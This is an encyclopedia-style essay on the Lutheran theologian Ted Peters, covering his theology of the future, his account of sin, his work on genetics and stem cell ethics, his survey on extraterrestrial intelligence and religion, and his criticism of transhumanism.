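# Ted Peters: Lutheran theologian and scholar of science and religion

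## Education, early teaching and a theology of the future

Ted Peters (born 1941) is an American Lutheran theologian who has worked in Berkeley, California, since 1978. His field is systematic theology, which sets out Christian belief as a connected whole, from God and creation to salvation and the end of history. In *Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith*, a post on his Patheos blog, he describes the systematic theologian's job as constructing a coherent, comprehensive and applicable vision of how God relates to the world.

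Peters's opinions about artificial intelligence reach an audience beyond theologians, partly because he had already spent decades advising on other technologies. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a federal grant to study the ethics of the human genome project and seats on two bodies that dealt with stem cell research. He also co-edits the journal *Theology and Science* and is a founding expert of AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers into debates about AI.

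Peters calls this kind of work public theology, meaning theology addressed to the wider society as well as the church. In another blog post, *H+ 2* (2022), he says such theology begins in the church, goes through criticism in the university and then enters the general culture for the common good. The public theologian mostly clarifies what people in a debate mean and constructs a worldview in which their questions make sense.

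### Training and posts

Peters grew up near Detroit. In AI and Faith's *Interview with Dr. Ted Peters*, he recalls that his father was an automotive engineer with 22 patents, that the basement was full of tools, and that a brother wore a watch with no face so that he could see the gears turn. Peters learned to use a screwdriver "but not much more". He says this household may have drawn his attention to the verse in Isaiah where God promises new heavens and a new earth. He gave this account late in his career, and his education probably explains that interest better.

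He earned a BA at Michigan State University in 1963 and an MDiv, the professional degree for clergy, at Trinity Lutheran Seminary in Columbus, Ohio, in 1967. He spent the next year at the University of Heidelberg and then moved to the University of Chicago, where he received an MA in 1970 and a PhD in 1973.

His thesis, *Method and Truth*, dealt with the German thinkers Hans-Georg Gadamer and Wolfhart Pannenberg. Gadamer, a philosopher at Heidelberg, had argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that readers always bring the assumptions of their own time to an old text, and that they understand it when its outlook and theirs meet. Pannenberg, a Lutheran theologian, held that God is known through history, and that Christian claims about past events must face historical inquiry like any other claims. Together, these views raise the question of how anyone can know the truth about history as a whole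 if every reader stands at one particular point in it. Peters returned to both thinkers in a 1975 article for *The Journal of Religion*. His thesis committee consisted of the Catholic theologian David Tracy, the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, and the Protestant theologians Langdon Gilkey and Schubert Ogden.

Peters was also a pastor at Trinity Lutheran Church in Chicago from 1970 to 1972. He then taught religion and philosophy at Newberry College, a Lutheran college in South Carolina, until 1976. From there he moved to Loyola University, a Jesuit school in New Orleans, where he taught religious studies until 1978. During these years he translated an essay by Pannenberg, helped direct a Pannenberg group at the American Academy of Religion, and published a book about flying saucers.

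In 1978 he became professor of systematic theology at Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary in Berkeley, which trains Lutheran clergy and is now part of California Lutheran University. The seminary also belongs to the Graduate Theological Union, a consortium in which schools of several denominations share doctoral teaching. Peters therefore taught future Lutheran pastors and also, as Day1's *The Rev. Dr. Ted Peters* notes, doctoral students at an institution that draws on many religious traditions. He served as interim president of the seminary from 2003 to 2005 and retired from full-time teaching in spring 2012. That August his colleagues published an issue of *Currents in Theology and Mission* in his honour, *Back to God's Future*. He is now professor emeritus.

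### The futurism of the 1970s

The first technological debate Peters joined was about growth. Futurists of the 1970s tried to predict where trends in population, resources, pollution and technology would lead. The best-known group was the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to warn of collapse. Peters told AI and Faith that when he left graduate school he wanted to connect this secular futurism with what he took to be God's future.

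Peters thought the futurists shared a method, which he labelled "understanding, decision, and control". They first tried to understand present trends, then separated the possible futures from the probable ones and decided which they preferred. Control meant acting to bring that future about. He says people had long handled technology this way, and that the futurists extended the habit to society at large.

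Between 1974 and 1980, Peters produced ten articles, talks and sermons with "future" or "futures" in the title. He also published two books on the subject, *Futures: Human and Divine* (1978) and *Fear, Faith, and the Future* (1980). The first book's title pairs the two futures he would later define in his theology. In July 1980 he presented a paper on religion in post-industrial society to futurists at the First Global Conference on the Future in Toronto, and the magazine *The Futurist* printed it that October.

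Peters compares the scientists who issued these warnings to the prophet Amos. By his account, hardly anyone in power listened except President Jimmy Carter and Senator Ted Kennedy, and America stopped listening after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. This is too sweeping, since the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, under Reagan. But the disappointment matters for Peters's theology. He says people understood the trend and could have chosen to change course but didn't, and he still cites the episode as evidence that human beings can't plan their way out of their own failings.

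### *God: The World's Future*

Peters set out his mature position in *God: The World's Future* (1992), which he revised in 2000 and 2015. According to a review of the second edition, prominent theologians had welcomed the original as the first consciously postmodern systematic theology. Peters uses "postmodern" mainly to mean a desire to recover wholeness in a culture that modern thought has split into parts, which has little to do with the idea that truth is relative. He makes eschatology, the branch of theology concerned with the final future of humanity and the world, govern all the other branches.

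Peters's theology of the future starts from Pannenberg's view that only the end of history will settle what any event meant, because an event's meaning depends on what comes after it. The armistice of November 1918, for example, looked like the end of a war to end all wars, but after 1939 it looked like a pause between two wars. On this view, theologians' statements are provisional, however firmly they make them. Michael Aune, a colleague at the seminary, explains in *Currents in Theology and Mission* that Peters accepts this. Peters offers the Christian picture of reality as something close to a hypothesis, to be judged by how much it illuminates.

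But nobody has seen the end. Peters answers this difficulty with prolepsis, the appearance of a future reality ahead of time. His chief example is the resurrection of Jesus. He believes that what happened to Jesus at Easter will happen to the whole creation. John B. King, in a 2019 review for Reading Religion, *The Futurist Theology of Ted Peters*, compares prolepsis to a film preview. The comparison fits because a preview usually contains pieces of the film, and Peters treats Easter as the first piece of the new creation. His argument depends heavily on the resurrection, though, and gives anyone who doubts that Jesus rose little other reason to expect a new creation.

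Peters then distinguishes two kinds of future with Latin terms that the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann also used. *Futurum* is the future that grows out of present causes. People make it from what the past has left them, as in technological progress. *Adventus* is the future that comes from God and that present causes cannot produce.

Suppose a laboratory develops an injection that repairs heart muscle after a heart attack. This is *futurum*, because researchers built it on earlier biology, drugs and funding, and an observer with enough information might have predicted it. The patient lives another fifteen years. Peters would celebrate, since he told AI and Faith that he wants to shout from the rooftops at a medical breakthrough. But the patient still eventually dies, and a repaired heart doesn't make them kinder or more honest. Resurrection, for Peters, is *adventus*. It comes after death,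 transforms the person along with the rest of creation, and can't be reached through a series of better injections. The treatment and the resurrection don't compete, but Peters warns against expecting the treatment to accomplish what resurrection does.

The two futures are also connected in the present. In *H+ 2* Peters writes that *adventus* continually frees people from the control of past causes, and that they could not make anything new without this freedom. On this view, even laboratory researchers owe their freedom to invent to God. Peters describes them as created co-creators, the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner's term for beings whom God made and called to share in creating.

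In *Anticipating Omega* (2006) Peters developed this idea further and called it "retroactive ontology". Ontology is the study of what exists, and Peters claimed that what a thing *is*, as well as what it means, depends on what it will finally become. Robert John Russell, a physicist and theologian who founded the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley, tried to restate this for scientists in *Currents in Theology and Mission*. On the ordinary view, a young star has many possible futures, a few of which include hummingbirds, and nature or God realises one of them. On Peters' view, God wants a particular future and makes sure that the present contains it as a possibility. God does this from the immediate future, cancelling some of the tendencies that past causes have built up, keeping others and adding new ones.

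Russell acknowledges that his version requires nature to leave outcomes open at many levels, perhaps all of them, and he thinks only quantum mechanics currently gives scientific support for reading nature that way. For the other levels he makes what he calls a "leap of faith". He also sees evidence that the idea is fruitful in versions of electromagnetism and quantum mechanics that treat past and future symmetrically. That reading of the physics seems generous, because these versions are built to give the same predictions as the standard ones, so a physicist can use them without believing that the future acts on the present.

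Peters's view that God has already secured the end of history raises the question of how free people are before then. Carol Jacobson, another contributor to the same issue, compares him with the open theists, evangelical theologians who hold that God gives up complete knowledge of the future so that creatures can act freely. Peters objects that they treat power as a pie of fixed size, so that more for God means less for the world. He thinks God's power is what makes human freedom possible. This answers the worry that God's activity crowds out ours reasonably well. It does less to answer the narrower worry that, on his account, people can affect the course of history but cannot prevent its outcome. Jacobson counts that as a strength, because Peters can say that God will save the world, while an open theist can only say "perhaps".

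In *An Exploration of Proleptic Ethics*, a reprinted chapter of the 1992 book, Peters takes up the further charge that a guaranteed ending might encourage people to sit and wait for it, and replies that hope is a stimulus because people who expect a just world notice how unjust the present one is. He reasons back from the promised kingdom of God to what people should do now. Seven "middle axioms" connect this vision to particular decisions, and they include providing for posterity, protecting human dignity and distinguishing needs from wants. The first is to project a vision of the coming order, and here he cites the futurists, who also thought that change starts with a picture of a preferred future. He also borrows the Club of Rome's name for the global crisis, the "world problematique". He still uses the method of the 1970s, with God's promise supplying the preferred future that the futurists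 had to choose for themselves.

### Why progress does not cure sin

Peters thought the futurists lacked an account of why people who know better do harm. He supplied one in *Sin: Radical Evil in Soul and Society* (1994). The book follows a path of seven steps, which his website, Ted's Timely Take, lists in *About the Book*: anxiety, unfaith, pride, concupiscence, self-justification, cruelty and blasphemy.

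Peters's account of sin starts with anxiety, which is not wicked in itself. Anxiety is the fear of loss, and ultimately of death, and everyone has it. Juliette Trudeau (1996), reviewing *Sin* for the journal *Consensus*, reports that Peters regards it as both a call from God and the breeding ground of sin. People who were loved early in life can respond to it with trust. When trust fails (unfaith), people start to protect themselves. They put themselves first (pride) and then crave what others have (concupiscence).

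Good things most clearly turn harmful in self-justification. Patheos' *More on Sin* sums up this step as looking good while making scapegoats of others. The person uses real moral standards as a weapon. Cruelty comes next, followed by blasphemy, the last step. Blasphemy takes the same pattern to its extreme, since Peters defines it as misusing the symbols of God so that they keep people from receiving God's grace. By then a person may have reached radical evil, which Peters, as quoted in ICSA's 1995 review of the book, defines as evil "consciously embraced for its own sake".

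Trudeau found the case for anxiety well argued, though she thought Peters' treatment of women's experience was paternalistic and some of his new terminology difficult. The sequence is a theologian's analysis, drawing on Augustine, Reinhold Niebuhr and Freudian psychology, rather than a tested theory of how people go wrong. It applies to technology because a new tool doesn't remove the fear of loss and can let a frightened person do more damage.

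Peters sometimes claims more than this. He told AI and Faith that no amount of technological progress can improve the human condition by reducing "sin, evil, suffering, and destruction". Taken literally, that is false at least about suffering, because anaesthesia has reduced a great deal of it. It is also hard to reconcile with his delight in medical breakthroughs. He can defend the narrower claim that technology does not change the source of sin, and his distinction between *futurum* and *adventus* requires only that.

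### Critics of the system

In 2017 the *International Journal of Systematic Theology* had Peters and Paul Hinlicky, an American Lutheran theologian, assess each other's books. Hinlicky, who had just published a systematic theology, *Beloved Community*, reviewed the third edition of *God: The World's Future*. *Cross, Contestation and Consummation* (Hinlicky, 2017) traces Peters' approach to Paul Tillich's "method of correlation", in which the theologian identifies the questions people in a culture are asking and answers them by drawing on Christian symbols. Hinlicky's own approach comes from Karl Barth, who thought theology should begin from God's revelation. Hinlicky endorses Peters' claim to be stating a truth about God as the world's future, but doubts whether the book sustains that claim. He concludes that its "progressive" method is not fully adequate to the present spiritual situation.

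The worry behind this is serious. If theologians take their questions from the culture, it may also limit their answers, and in trying to be intelligible to modern people they could end up telling them what they already half believe. But theologians who ignore the culture's questions will have trouble speaking to people outside the church, whom Peters plainly wants to reach.

Peters (2017) doesn't settle the matter in his half of the exchange, *Classical, Critical and Constructive*, which questions Hinlicky's book more than it defends Peters's own method. He mostly examines Hinlicky's doctrine of the Trinity. He places it in a movement that began with Barth and the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, and asks whether that movement is compatible with the older idea of God found in both Christianity and Islam.

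Lauri Jäntti's *Prolepticism* (2017), a full-length study from Finland, treats prolepsis as the structure that holds together Peters' theology, his dialogue with science and his ethics. Jäntti thinks prolepsis works well for creation and ethics but poorly for the doctrine of Christ, because it depends on what happened to Jesus at Easter and explains little about who he was or why he died. That could suggest that Jesus was an ordinary man whom God later adopted as Son. King, who took one of his doctorates at the Graduate Theological Union, replies in *Reading Religion* that this misses Peters' logic, since if the end determines what came before, the resurrection shows who Jesus had been all along.

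Peters expects theology and science to converge eventually because both study the same reality. Yet cosmologists predict that the universe will run down until nothing can live in it, while Peters predicts a glorious renewal. He responds that God will transform the cosmos, but King agrees with Jäntti that this only makes the conflict more obvious. Peters doesn't dispute the physics, and writes in *Anticipating Omega* that resurrected life is impossible under the current laws of nature.

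## Science and religion in Berkeley: genetics, stem cells and a journal

Robert John Russell, who had been teaching physics at Carleton College in Minnesota, moved to Berkeley in 1981 to start CTNS, three years after Peters arrived there. According to CTNS's *History*, Russell wanted the centre to teach future clergy about science, help churches work in a technological age, and give scientists, theologians and the public a place to discuss moral questions. Peters joined the centre's board in 1983, chaired it from 1988 to 1991 and was the centre's acting director in 1994–95.

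His CV lists only one earlier grant for work on a particular technology, $7,500 from the US Department of Energy in 1981 to study the ethics of where to put nuclear waste. He received much larger sums through CTNS.

### The genome grant and the course programme

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort, begun in the United States in the late 1980s, to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Its American funders reserved 3 to 5 per cent of the research money for work on the project's wider implications, according to Counterbalance's *The Person in Light of Human Genetics*. Peters won $450,000 of this from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the theological questions that the project raised. CTNS describes this as NIH's first award to a theological organisation. A list from the National Human Genome Research Institute also includes a national conference on genetics,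 religion and ethics, so Peters wasn't the only person working on religion.

Sources differ slightly on the dates. Peters's CV gives 1991 to 1995 and CTNS's *Programs* gives 1991 to 1994, while Peters told AI and Faith that he took charge of the grant in 1990. He was already working on the subject that year. *Genethics* (Lammers and Peters 1990), published in *The Christian Century* in October, discussed the ethics of genome research.

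The grant's abstract on Grantome describes a core group of a dozen scholars in genetics, theology and ethics who would meet twice a year for three years. They were to write papers, criticise one another's drafts by post, defend their own at a meeting and rewrite them. A separate committee would keep the group up to date on the science. The project held six conferences in America and Europe, and Peters edited a book from it, *Genetics: Issues of Social Justice* (1998).

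Peters says he applied to genetics the method he had used for ecology. In the 1970s scientists had issued the ecological warnings, and Peters wanted to join in loudly. In the 1990s, however, geneticists were mostly promising cures and the warnings came from other people, so listening to the scientists made him more hopeful about technology than many of its religious critics were.

From 1998 to 2002 Peters directed the Science and Religion Course Program, which CTNS had taken over from Gordon College. The John Templeton Foundation, a charity that supports research on science and religion, funded the programme through his largest grant, which was $16.6 million according to his CV. CTNS spent about a fifth of this, $3.4 million, on 336 awards of $10,000 each to institutions and professors who would create new courses. The programme also ran some 50 conferences and workshops on how to teach the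 subject.

One award went to two professors at MUSC, a medical university in Charleston, for a graduate seminar on science and religion. Others paid for courses on Islam and medical science and on Islamic views of the Big Bang. The awards spread the subject well beyond Christian seminaries, which was one of the programme's aims. A single foundation with a strong interest in the dialogue between science and religion paid for much of the growth in teaching the subject.

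### The argument of *Playing God?*

Peters made his main case about genetics in *Playing God?* (1997). The second edition (2002) added chapters on cloning and stem cells.

Genetic determinism is the claim that people's genes fix what they are like and what they will do. Peters thinks the public believes a cruder version of this than molecular biologists do, and he calls the public's version the "gene myth". He uses "myth" to mean a framework through which people interpret new findings, whether or not they notice it. Some scientists encouraged the gene myth. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and was the first head of the American genome project, told *Time* that "in large measure, our fate is in our genes".

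According to Peters, the myth combines two conflicting beliefs. Puppet determinism holds that genes control us and that free will is an illusion. Promethean determinism, named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, holds that scientists who understand the genes can take control of them and direct human evolution. In a passage reprinted in First Things' *Genetic determinism*, Peters writes, "The genes determine the future; we want to determine the genes." A consistent believer in puppet determinism would have to say that genes also determined the geneticist's decision to intervene.

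Peters rejects determinism partly on scientific grounds. Genes influence most behaviour only modestly, and identical twins, who start with the same DNA, still make different choices. He also emphasises the number of human genes. Scientists had expected about 100,000, but in 2001 they estimated around 30,000, while rice was thought to have 50,000. These estimates counted against explaining human complexity by the number of genes. But they are weak evidence for free will, because a small number of genes could still control behaviour tightly. The twins are better evidence, but they show only that genes don't determine everything, and environment might determine the rest.

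Peters wants to add a third factor, the self that deliberates and chooses. He concedes in *The Gene Myth* that nobody can rigorously prove free will. He claims only that people who believe in it need not feel threatened by genome research, which seems right.

The gene myth also includes a commandment, "thou shalt not play God". Peters points out that the phrase comes from ordinary speech, especially around hospitals, and that standard theological dictionaries don't include it. He thinks it has very little content and mainly means "stop". It also suggests that DNA is sacred in a way the rest of the body is not. In an interview with Counterbalance, a website on science and religion, he traces this idea to the 1950s, when people talked about finding the secret of life and then decided that DNA was it.

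His alternative starts from love of neighbour. He thinks Christians should use genetics to reduce suffering and help people flourish, a duty that ethicists call beneficence. If researchers could correct the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, but a government banned the work because it sounded like playing God, children would go on getting the disease. Peters thinks the ban's supporters would have to justify that. But he also writes that caution is always good advice and that a new treatment shouldn't create new injustices.

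Peters is right that the phrase "playing God" isn't an argument by itself, but people often use it as shorthand for one. Changes to sperm, eggs or early embryos, known as germline changes, pass to descendants who had no say, and so would any mistakes. Someone who calls this "playing God" may mean that no one is wise enough to make such decisions for later generations. To answer that objection, Peters has to discuss the risks and consent, because showing that the slogan is empty isn't enough.

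He took up the risks more directly when CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes, became widely available. His article *Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?* appeared in *Religion and the New Technologies* (Herzfeld, 2017), a collection on religious responses to technology. Peters compares bioethicists to drivers at a traffic light. Enthusiasts see green, because they believe scientists should do whatever they can do, and opponents see red. Peters sees yellow and drives on carefully, both with germline changes and with treatments that affect only the patient. His theological reason is that God does new things and made human beings in the divine image, so creativity belongs to human nature.

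He calls this the Precautionary Principle, but his version is permissive. Its supporters usually want developers to show that a technology is reasonably safe before going ahead, whereas Peters lets them proceed while they keep assessing the risk. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and scientists around the world condemned him for acting without adequate evidence of safety. His experiment presumably violated Peters's rule too. It's less clear who has the authority under that rule to stop a developer who has misjudged the risk.

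### Stem cells and the status of the embryo

Stem cell research was a harder case for Peters, because taking the cells destroyed human embryos, which many Christians regard as human lives. Scientists first isolated stem cells from human embryos in 1998, using embryos about five days old. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged hearts, nerves and other organs.

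Peters defended the research in *The Stem Cell Debate* (2007) and in *Sacred Cells? Why Christians Should Support Stem Cell Research* (2008), which he wrote with the ethicist Karen Lebacqz and the theologian Gaymon Bennett. He again relied heavily on beneficence, arguing that if the cells might heal people who are sick or paralysed, love of neighbour gives Christians a strong reason to support the research.

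Opponents, including the Catholic Church, reply that the embryo is a neighbour too. From conception it has its own human genome, and it grows into an adult with no obvious point at which it becomes a different kind of thing. Any later line, such as birth or the first brain activity, therefore looks arbitrary. On this view, killing an embryo to cure thousands of patients is wrong, just as killing a child to cure them would be. An appeal to beneficence can't answer this objection, since the duty to help neighbours doesn't settle who counts as a neighbour.

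So Peters has to argue about the embryo's status. One of his arguments, which follows from his attack on the gene myth, is that if a unique genome made someone a person, identical twins would be one person. An embryo can also split into twins during roughly its first two weeks, which suggests to him that it isn't yet a definite individual. Defenders of the embryo can fairly reply that a flatworm cut in half can also become two worms, even though it was one worm before the cut.

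Peters's other reply is theological. He thinks human dignity comes more from the future that God intends for people (his *adventus*) than from their biological origin, and that we anticipate this future when we treat others as having dignity. This fits the rest of his theology, but it doesn't clearly favour the research. If a thing is what it will finally become, as he argued in *Anticipating Omega*, there seems to be a strong case that an embryo that would grow into a person already is one. He can answer that many of the embryos used in the research were left over from fertility treatment and that clinics would have discarded them. This is probably his best practical argument, because it shows that the research need not deprive any embryo of a life it would otherwise have had, though it won't persuade someone who thinks the clinics shouldn't have created spare embryos.

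In 2007, while the debate was still going on, researchers turned human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. Opponents of embryonic stem cell research could then support much of the same medicine without accepting the destruction of embryos. Scientists kept using embryonic cells, partly for comparison, but patients' needs were no longer as strong an argument for doing so.

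Peters also advised institutions that did or funded this research. He lists himself as a member of the ethics advisory board of Geron, a California biotechnology company, from 1998 to 2002. Geron had helped pay for the 1998 discovery and hoped to sell treatments based on it. Lebacqz chaired the board. In 1999 its members published a statement accepting the research on conditions that included informed consent from the couples who donated embryos and a ban on reproductive cloning.

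Geron had an interest in the outcome, because a company gains respectability when theologians and ethicists approve its work, even with conditions. It is also unlikely to appoint advisers who reject that work altogether. This doesn't show that Peters tailored his views to suit Geron, since *Playing God?* had set out the same reasoning a year before he joined. Readers of *Sacred Cells?* should still know that two of its three authors had advised the company.

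From 2005 to 2015 he served on the standards working group of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, the agency that California voters created in 2004 to fund stem cell research. The group recommended ethical rules for the research, while a separate group reviewed funding applications. Voters had already decided that the research should go ahead, and in both posts Peters helped decide how to do it.

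### *Theology and Science*

Peters and Russell founded the journal *Theology and Science* for CTNS, and its first volume came out in 2003. Peters's CV lists him as editor from 2000, so he presumably counts the years of preparation. He was already editing *Dialog*, a journal of theology, and edited both until 2007.

*Theology and Science* is a peer-reviewed quarterly of articles and book reviews. Its subjects follow those of CTNS, whose scholars concentrate on physics, cosmology, evolution and genetics, and also discuss neuroscience and technology. Russell opened the first issue with a piece about the centre's logo, which shows the Golden Gate Bridge with a gap in the middle. Stanford Magazine's *God, and the Details* (2000) traces the image to a 1936 photograph of the bridge under construction.

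Peters has used the editorials to comment on current debates in a freer style than a research article allows. *Playing God with Frankenstein*, from 2018, returned to the theme of his genetics book two hundred years after Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*. He has also published longer work in the journal, including a 2009 article on extraterrestrial intelligence.

### Would aliens end religion?

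Peters had published his book on flying saucers in 1977, and he came back to the subject with a survey in 2008. Some scientists had predicted that contact with an alien civilisation would throw the world's religions into crisis. Peters and Froehlig, in *The Peters ETI Religious Crisis Survey*, set out to test this by asking believers. (ETI stands for extraterrestrial intelligence, and Julie Froehlig was Peters's research assistant.)

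Peters and Froehlig collected 1,325 responses, 1,171 of them online. According to Counterbalance's *Subject Recruitment*, they emailed religious leaders and other contacts and asked them to forward the survey, and then blogs picked it up, including one at *Wired*. Froehlig also handed out paper copies in seminary dining halls, with chocolate and alien-shaped lollipops as an incentive. About two thirds of respondents were Christians, and 205 described themselves as non-religious. Only 14 Muslims and 14 Hindus took part, too few for Peters to analyse separately.

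The survey asked people whether they agreed that official confirmation of intelligent beings on another planet would undercut their own beliefs so badly that those beliefs would face a crisis. It then asked the same about their religious tradition, and finally about the world's religions in general. Counterbalance's *Appendix 3* gives these results for religious respondents:

| What would face a crisis? | Agree | Disagree |
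|---|---|---|
| My own beliefs | 5% | 89% |
| My religious tradition | 12% | 78% |
| The world's religions | 33% | 40% |

The remaining respondents took neither side. Among the non-religious, 69% expected a crisis for the world's religions, about twice the share among believers. Peters concludes in Counterbalance's *Analysis of Responses to Questions 3-5* that non-religious people misjudge how fragile religion is. He also writes that a slight majority of believers rejected the idea of a general crisis, but only 40% did. Among all respondents, 41% expected such a crisis and 35% didn't.

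The respondents chose to take part, and people who answer a survey about aliens are probably more comfortable with the idea than people who don't. Peters reports a probability below one in 10,000 that chance produced the gap between religious and non-religious respondents, but that calculation can't correct for self-selection. The survey shows that many believers in several traditions think the discovery of extraterrestrial life would cause no trouble for their faith, which is enough to refute the claim that religious people generally dread it. The
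 share of the world's believers who feel this way can't be estimated from these responses. A Roper poll of Americans that Peters cites gives better support on that point, since 88% of those polled said an announcement of such a discovery would have no impact on their religious beliefs.

Both results are also forecasts, and people may be poor judges of how they would react to something so strange. The table suggests that they think other people's faith is shakier than their own. Peters and Froehlig reply in *Conclusion* that believers know their own beliefs best and that anyone who predicts a collapse has to supply evidence for it. This reply is reasonable, but Peters later went further in *ETI Myth*, an online encyclopaedia entry, and wrote that the data falsify the prediction, which no survey taken before contact could do.

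Peters calls the larger story behind the prediction the "ETI myth". It begins with the assumption that evolution naturally leads to progress, so older civilisations must be far ahead of us in science, and their science must have made them morally better and ended war. When they make contact, human religions will collapse and science will bring peace to the earth. Peters quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who speculated that aliens might remove evil behaviour genetically and become "a race of saintly beings". He also cites Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien radio signals, who hoped that knowledge from another civilisation could help with poverty, energy and medicine.

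Peters objects that biologists such as Ernst Mayr find no built-in drive towards intelligence in evolution. He objects even more to the assumption that better science brings better morals, since the twentieth century had more advanced science than any before it and also had two world wars. Here he applies the argument of his book on sin to extraterrestrials. He thinks the scientists have turned a religious hope for salvation into a hope for rescue by aliens, and expect from technological progress (*futurum*) what only God can give.

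The criticism of the moral step is convincing, but it's less clear how many people believe the whole story. Peters assembles it from remarks by several scientists, some of whom were careful. Drake said that alien knowledge "could" help, a much weaker claim than salvation, and Davies thought religion might survive contact. Counterbalance's *Analysis of Responses to Questions 6-10* concedes that Peters's own survey found no widespread belief in rescue by aliens. Only 17% of respondents agreed that advanced aliens would be willing to come and help with world peace and ecological health, and about half had no view. However, the survey didn't poll astrobiologists as a group, and Peters mainly has them in mind.

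Peters is still open to the search itself. Since 2016 he has sat on an advisory panel of METI International, which is interested in sending messages to other civilisations. He also ran a CTNS project on astrotheology, the theological study of space science, that led to a book in 2018. In *Search For ETI In Science And Theology* (2026) he still recommends studying extraterrestrial intelligence scientifically rather than "believing in" it.

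## Transhumanism: criticism, replies and a qualified sympathy

Transhumanism, often shortened to H+, is a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence through technology. Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism* credits the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who hoped that humanity would deliberately transcend itself. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and within ten years it had several thousand members.

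Transhumanists disagree about a good deal, but a few proposals recur. One is radical life extension, which means stopping or reversing ageing. Another is uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person outlives the body. Many also expect a "singularity", when machines overtake human intelligence and old ways of predicting the future stop working. Eventually there would be posthumans, descendants so altered that they might count as a new species.

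### How Peters came to the subject

Peters told AI and Faith that the method he had used for ecology and genetics prepared him for nanotechnology, neuroscience and transhumanism. He gave a more personal reason for his interest in transhumanism in *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, a talk from about 2014. He said that Reagan's election had taken his future away, so he was now "a recovering futurist", and that he liked the transhumanists because they brought the future back.

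The biotechnology company Geron probably played a part too, because Peters encountered the hope of defeating death there before he wrote about transhumanism. He recalled in the talk that its founder, Michael West, originally hoped stem cells would let people live forever. Most of its scientists decided that nobody would live past 120, and aimed to keep people healthy until then.

Peters turned to the subject in print in 2005, with two articles. One of them, *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator*, doesn't mention transhumanism, but it contains the view of technology he later applied to it. Peters was answering John Caiazza, who had argued that technology was displacing religion through its practical success, without anyone having to refute religious beliefs. He agreed that technology affects daily life more than scientific theories do, but he saw no sign that religion was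 retreating. His own complaint came from Paul Tillich, who said that "technical reason" finds means but can't determine what they are for.

Peters was just as critical of the bioethicist Leon Kass, who wanted people to find meaning in their limits, including death, and to hold back some technology for that reason. Peters thought this came close to recommending that people do nothing about suffering. He answered Kass with Hefner's idea of the created co-creator. As Peters explained it, human beings depend on a cosmic and biological history they didn't choose, but they also create, altering both society and nature. They have a destiny in God's future, which gives their creating a direction and makes it a duty.

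His example is the Good Samaritan, who finds an injured man on the road. No hospital existed, so the Samaritan improvised one by paying an innkeeper to look after the man. The travellers who did nothing look immoral in the story, and Peters thinks Christians who leave technology to others risk copying them.

The idea of the co-creator implies that people should create, but not what they should create. Peters takes a test from Russell, that good technology anticipates the new creation, in which there will be no more crying or pain. The test works well for painkillers but is less helpful for life extension, because the same verse in Revelation includes the promise that "death will be no more", which a transhumanist could also quote. Karen Lebacqz, his co-author on stem cells, later used this promise to argue that Christians have reason to embrace enhancements that take away pain and even death.

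The other article, *The Soul of Trans-Humanism* (*Dialog*, 2005), compares medical therapy, genetic enhancement and uploading with Christian theories of the soul, which range from dualism (the soul is separate from the body) to materialism. Peters concludes that a person should be understood through relationships, and that the soul's relation to God is what matters for resurrection.

### The charge of naivety

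Peters's best-known criticism of transhumanism began as a paper for a workshop at Arizona State University in April 2008, where he was the only theologian among the five speakers. The online magazine *The Global Spiral* published it that June as "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future: Will Technological Progress Get Us There?" Peters argued that transhumanists are naive about progress because they leave out the human tendency to turn good into evil. He still wanted researchers in genetics and nanotechnology to go ahead with enhancement, under "constant watchfulness" for destructive uses.

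Peters begins his argument by assembling a transhumanist philosophy, mostly from Simon Young's *Designer Evolution* (2006). Young holds that the universe evolves towards greater complexity and that people have an innate will to evolve. He infers that they ought to keep expanding their abilities and take over from natural selection. Peters adds the view of the inventor Ray Kurzweil that technological progress is an extension of biological evolution, which makes the singularity seem inevitable.

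Peters objects that nature has no such direction. He put this most clearly in the later talk, citing the biologist Francisco Ayala, who says that the only measure of success in evolution is reproduction. Cockroaches do well by that measure and will probably outlast us. Peters says people have watched technology improve for two or three centuries and have projected that improvement onto nature.

Peters also does not think that cultural progress can be relied on to make people better. His example in the essay is the computer virus, which somebody writes purely to destroy. He doubts the view of some transhumanists that free markets protect people from evil. Here he draws on Reinhold Niebuhr and on Langdon Gilkey, his teacher in Chicago. Gilkey, who had lived through the Second World War, argued that every advance in science brings an equal advance in the power to destroy.

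Peters's last step is theological. He thinks transhumanists need a doctrine of progress to get them to utopia because they expect the future to grow out of the present (*futurum*), whereas Christians can hope for a transformation that God brings (*adventus*). He also argues that transhumanists are wrong to expect religion to stand in their way, since the God of Isaiah and Revelation promises to do new things and Christian hospitals are full of advanced machines. He sees a paradox in their programme because they set out to enhance humanity but end with posthumans replacing it.

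### Uploading and the soul

The essay counted uploading among the movement's aims. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) explains in *Transhumanism* that this aim rests on the belief that a mind ultimately consists of information. On Kurzweil's account, engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to capture the person's memories, skills and personality, then run the result on a powerful computer.

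Peters thinks this is an old idea in digital form. Plato and Descartes also believed that the real person could leave the body, and in Patheos' *Radical Life Extension?* he calls the operation a "soulechtomy", as if a surgeon had removed the soul. He also suspects that intelligence isn't confined to the brain. A friend in a robotics laboratory at MIT used to cite the example of a nightclub pianist, who can hold a conversation while his fingers keep playing the tune.

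The comparison with Descartes is only partly fair. Descartes thought the soul could exist without anything physical, but an uploaded mind would always need a machine. Peters half admits this when he jokes in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024) that such immortality lasts as long as we pay the electric bill. Someone can believe that the mind is a pattern in matter without believing that it can exist without matter.

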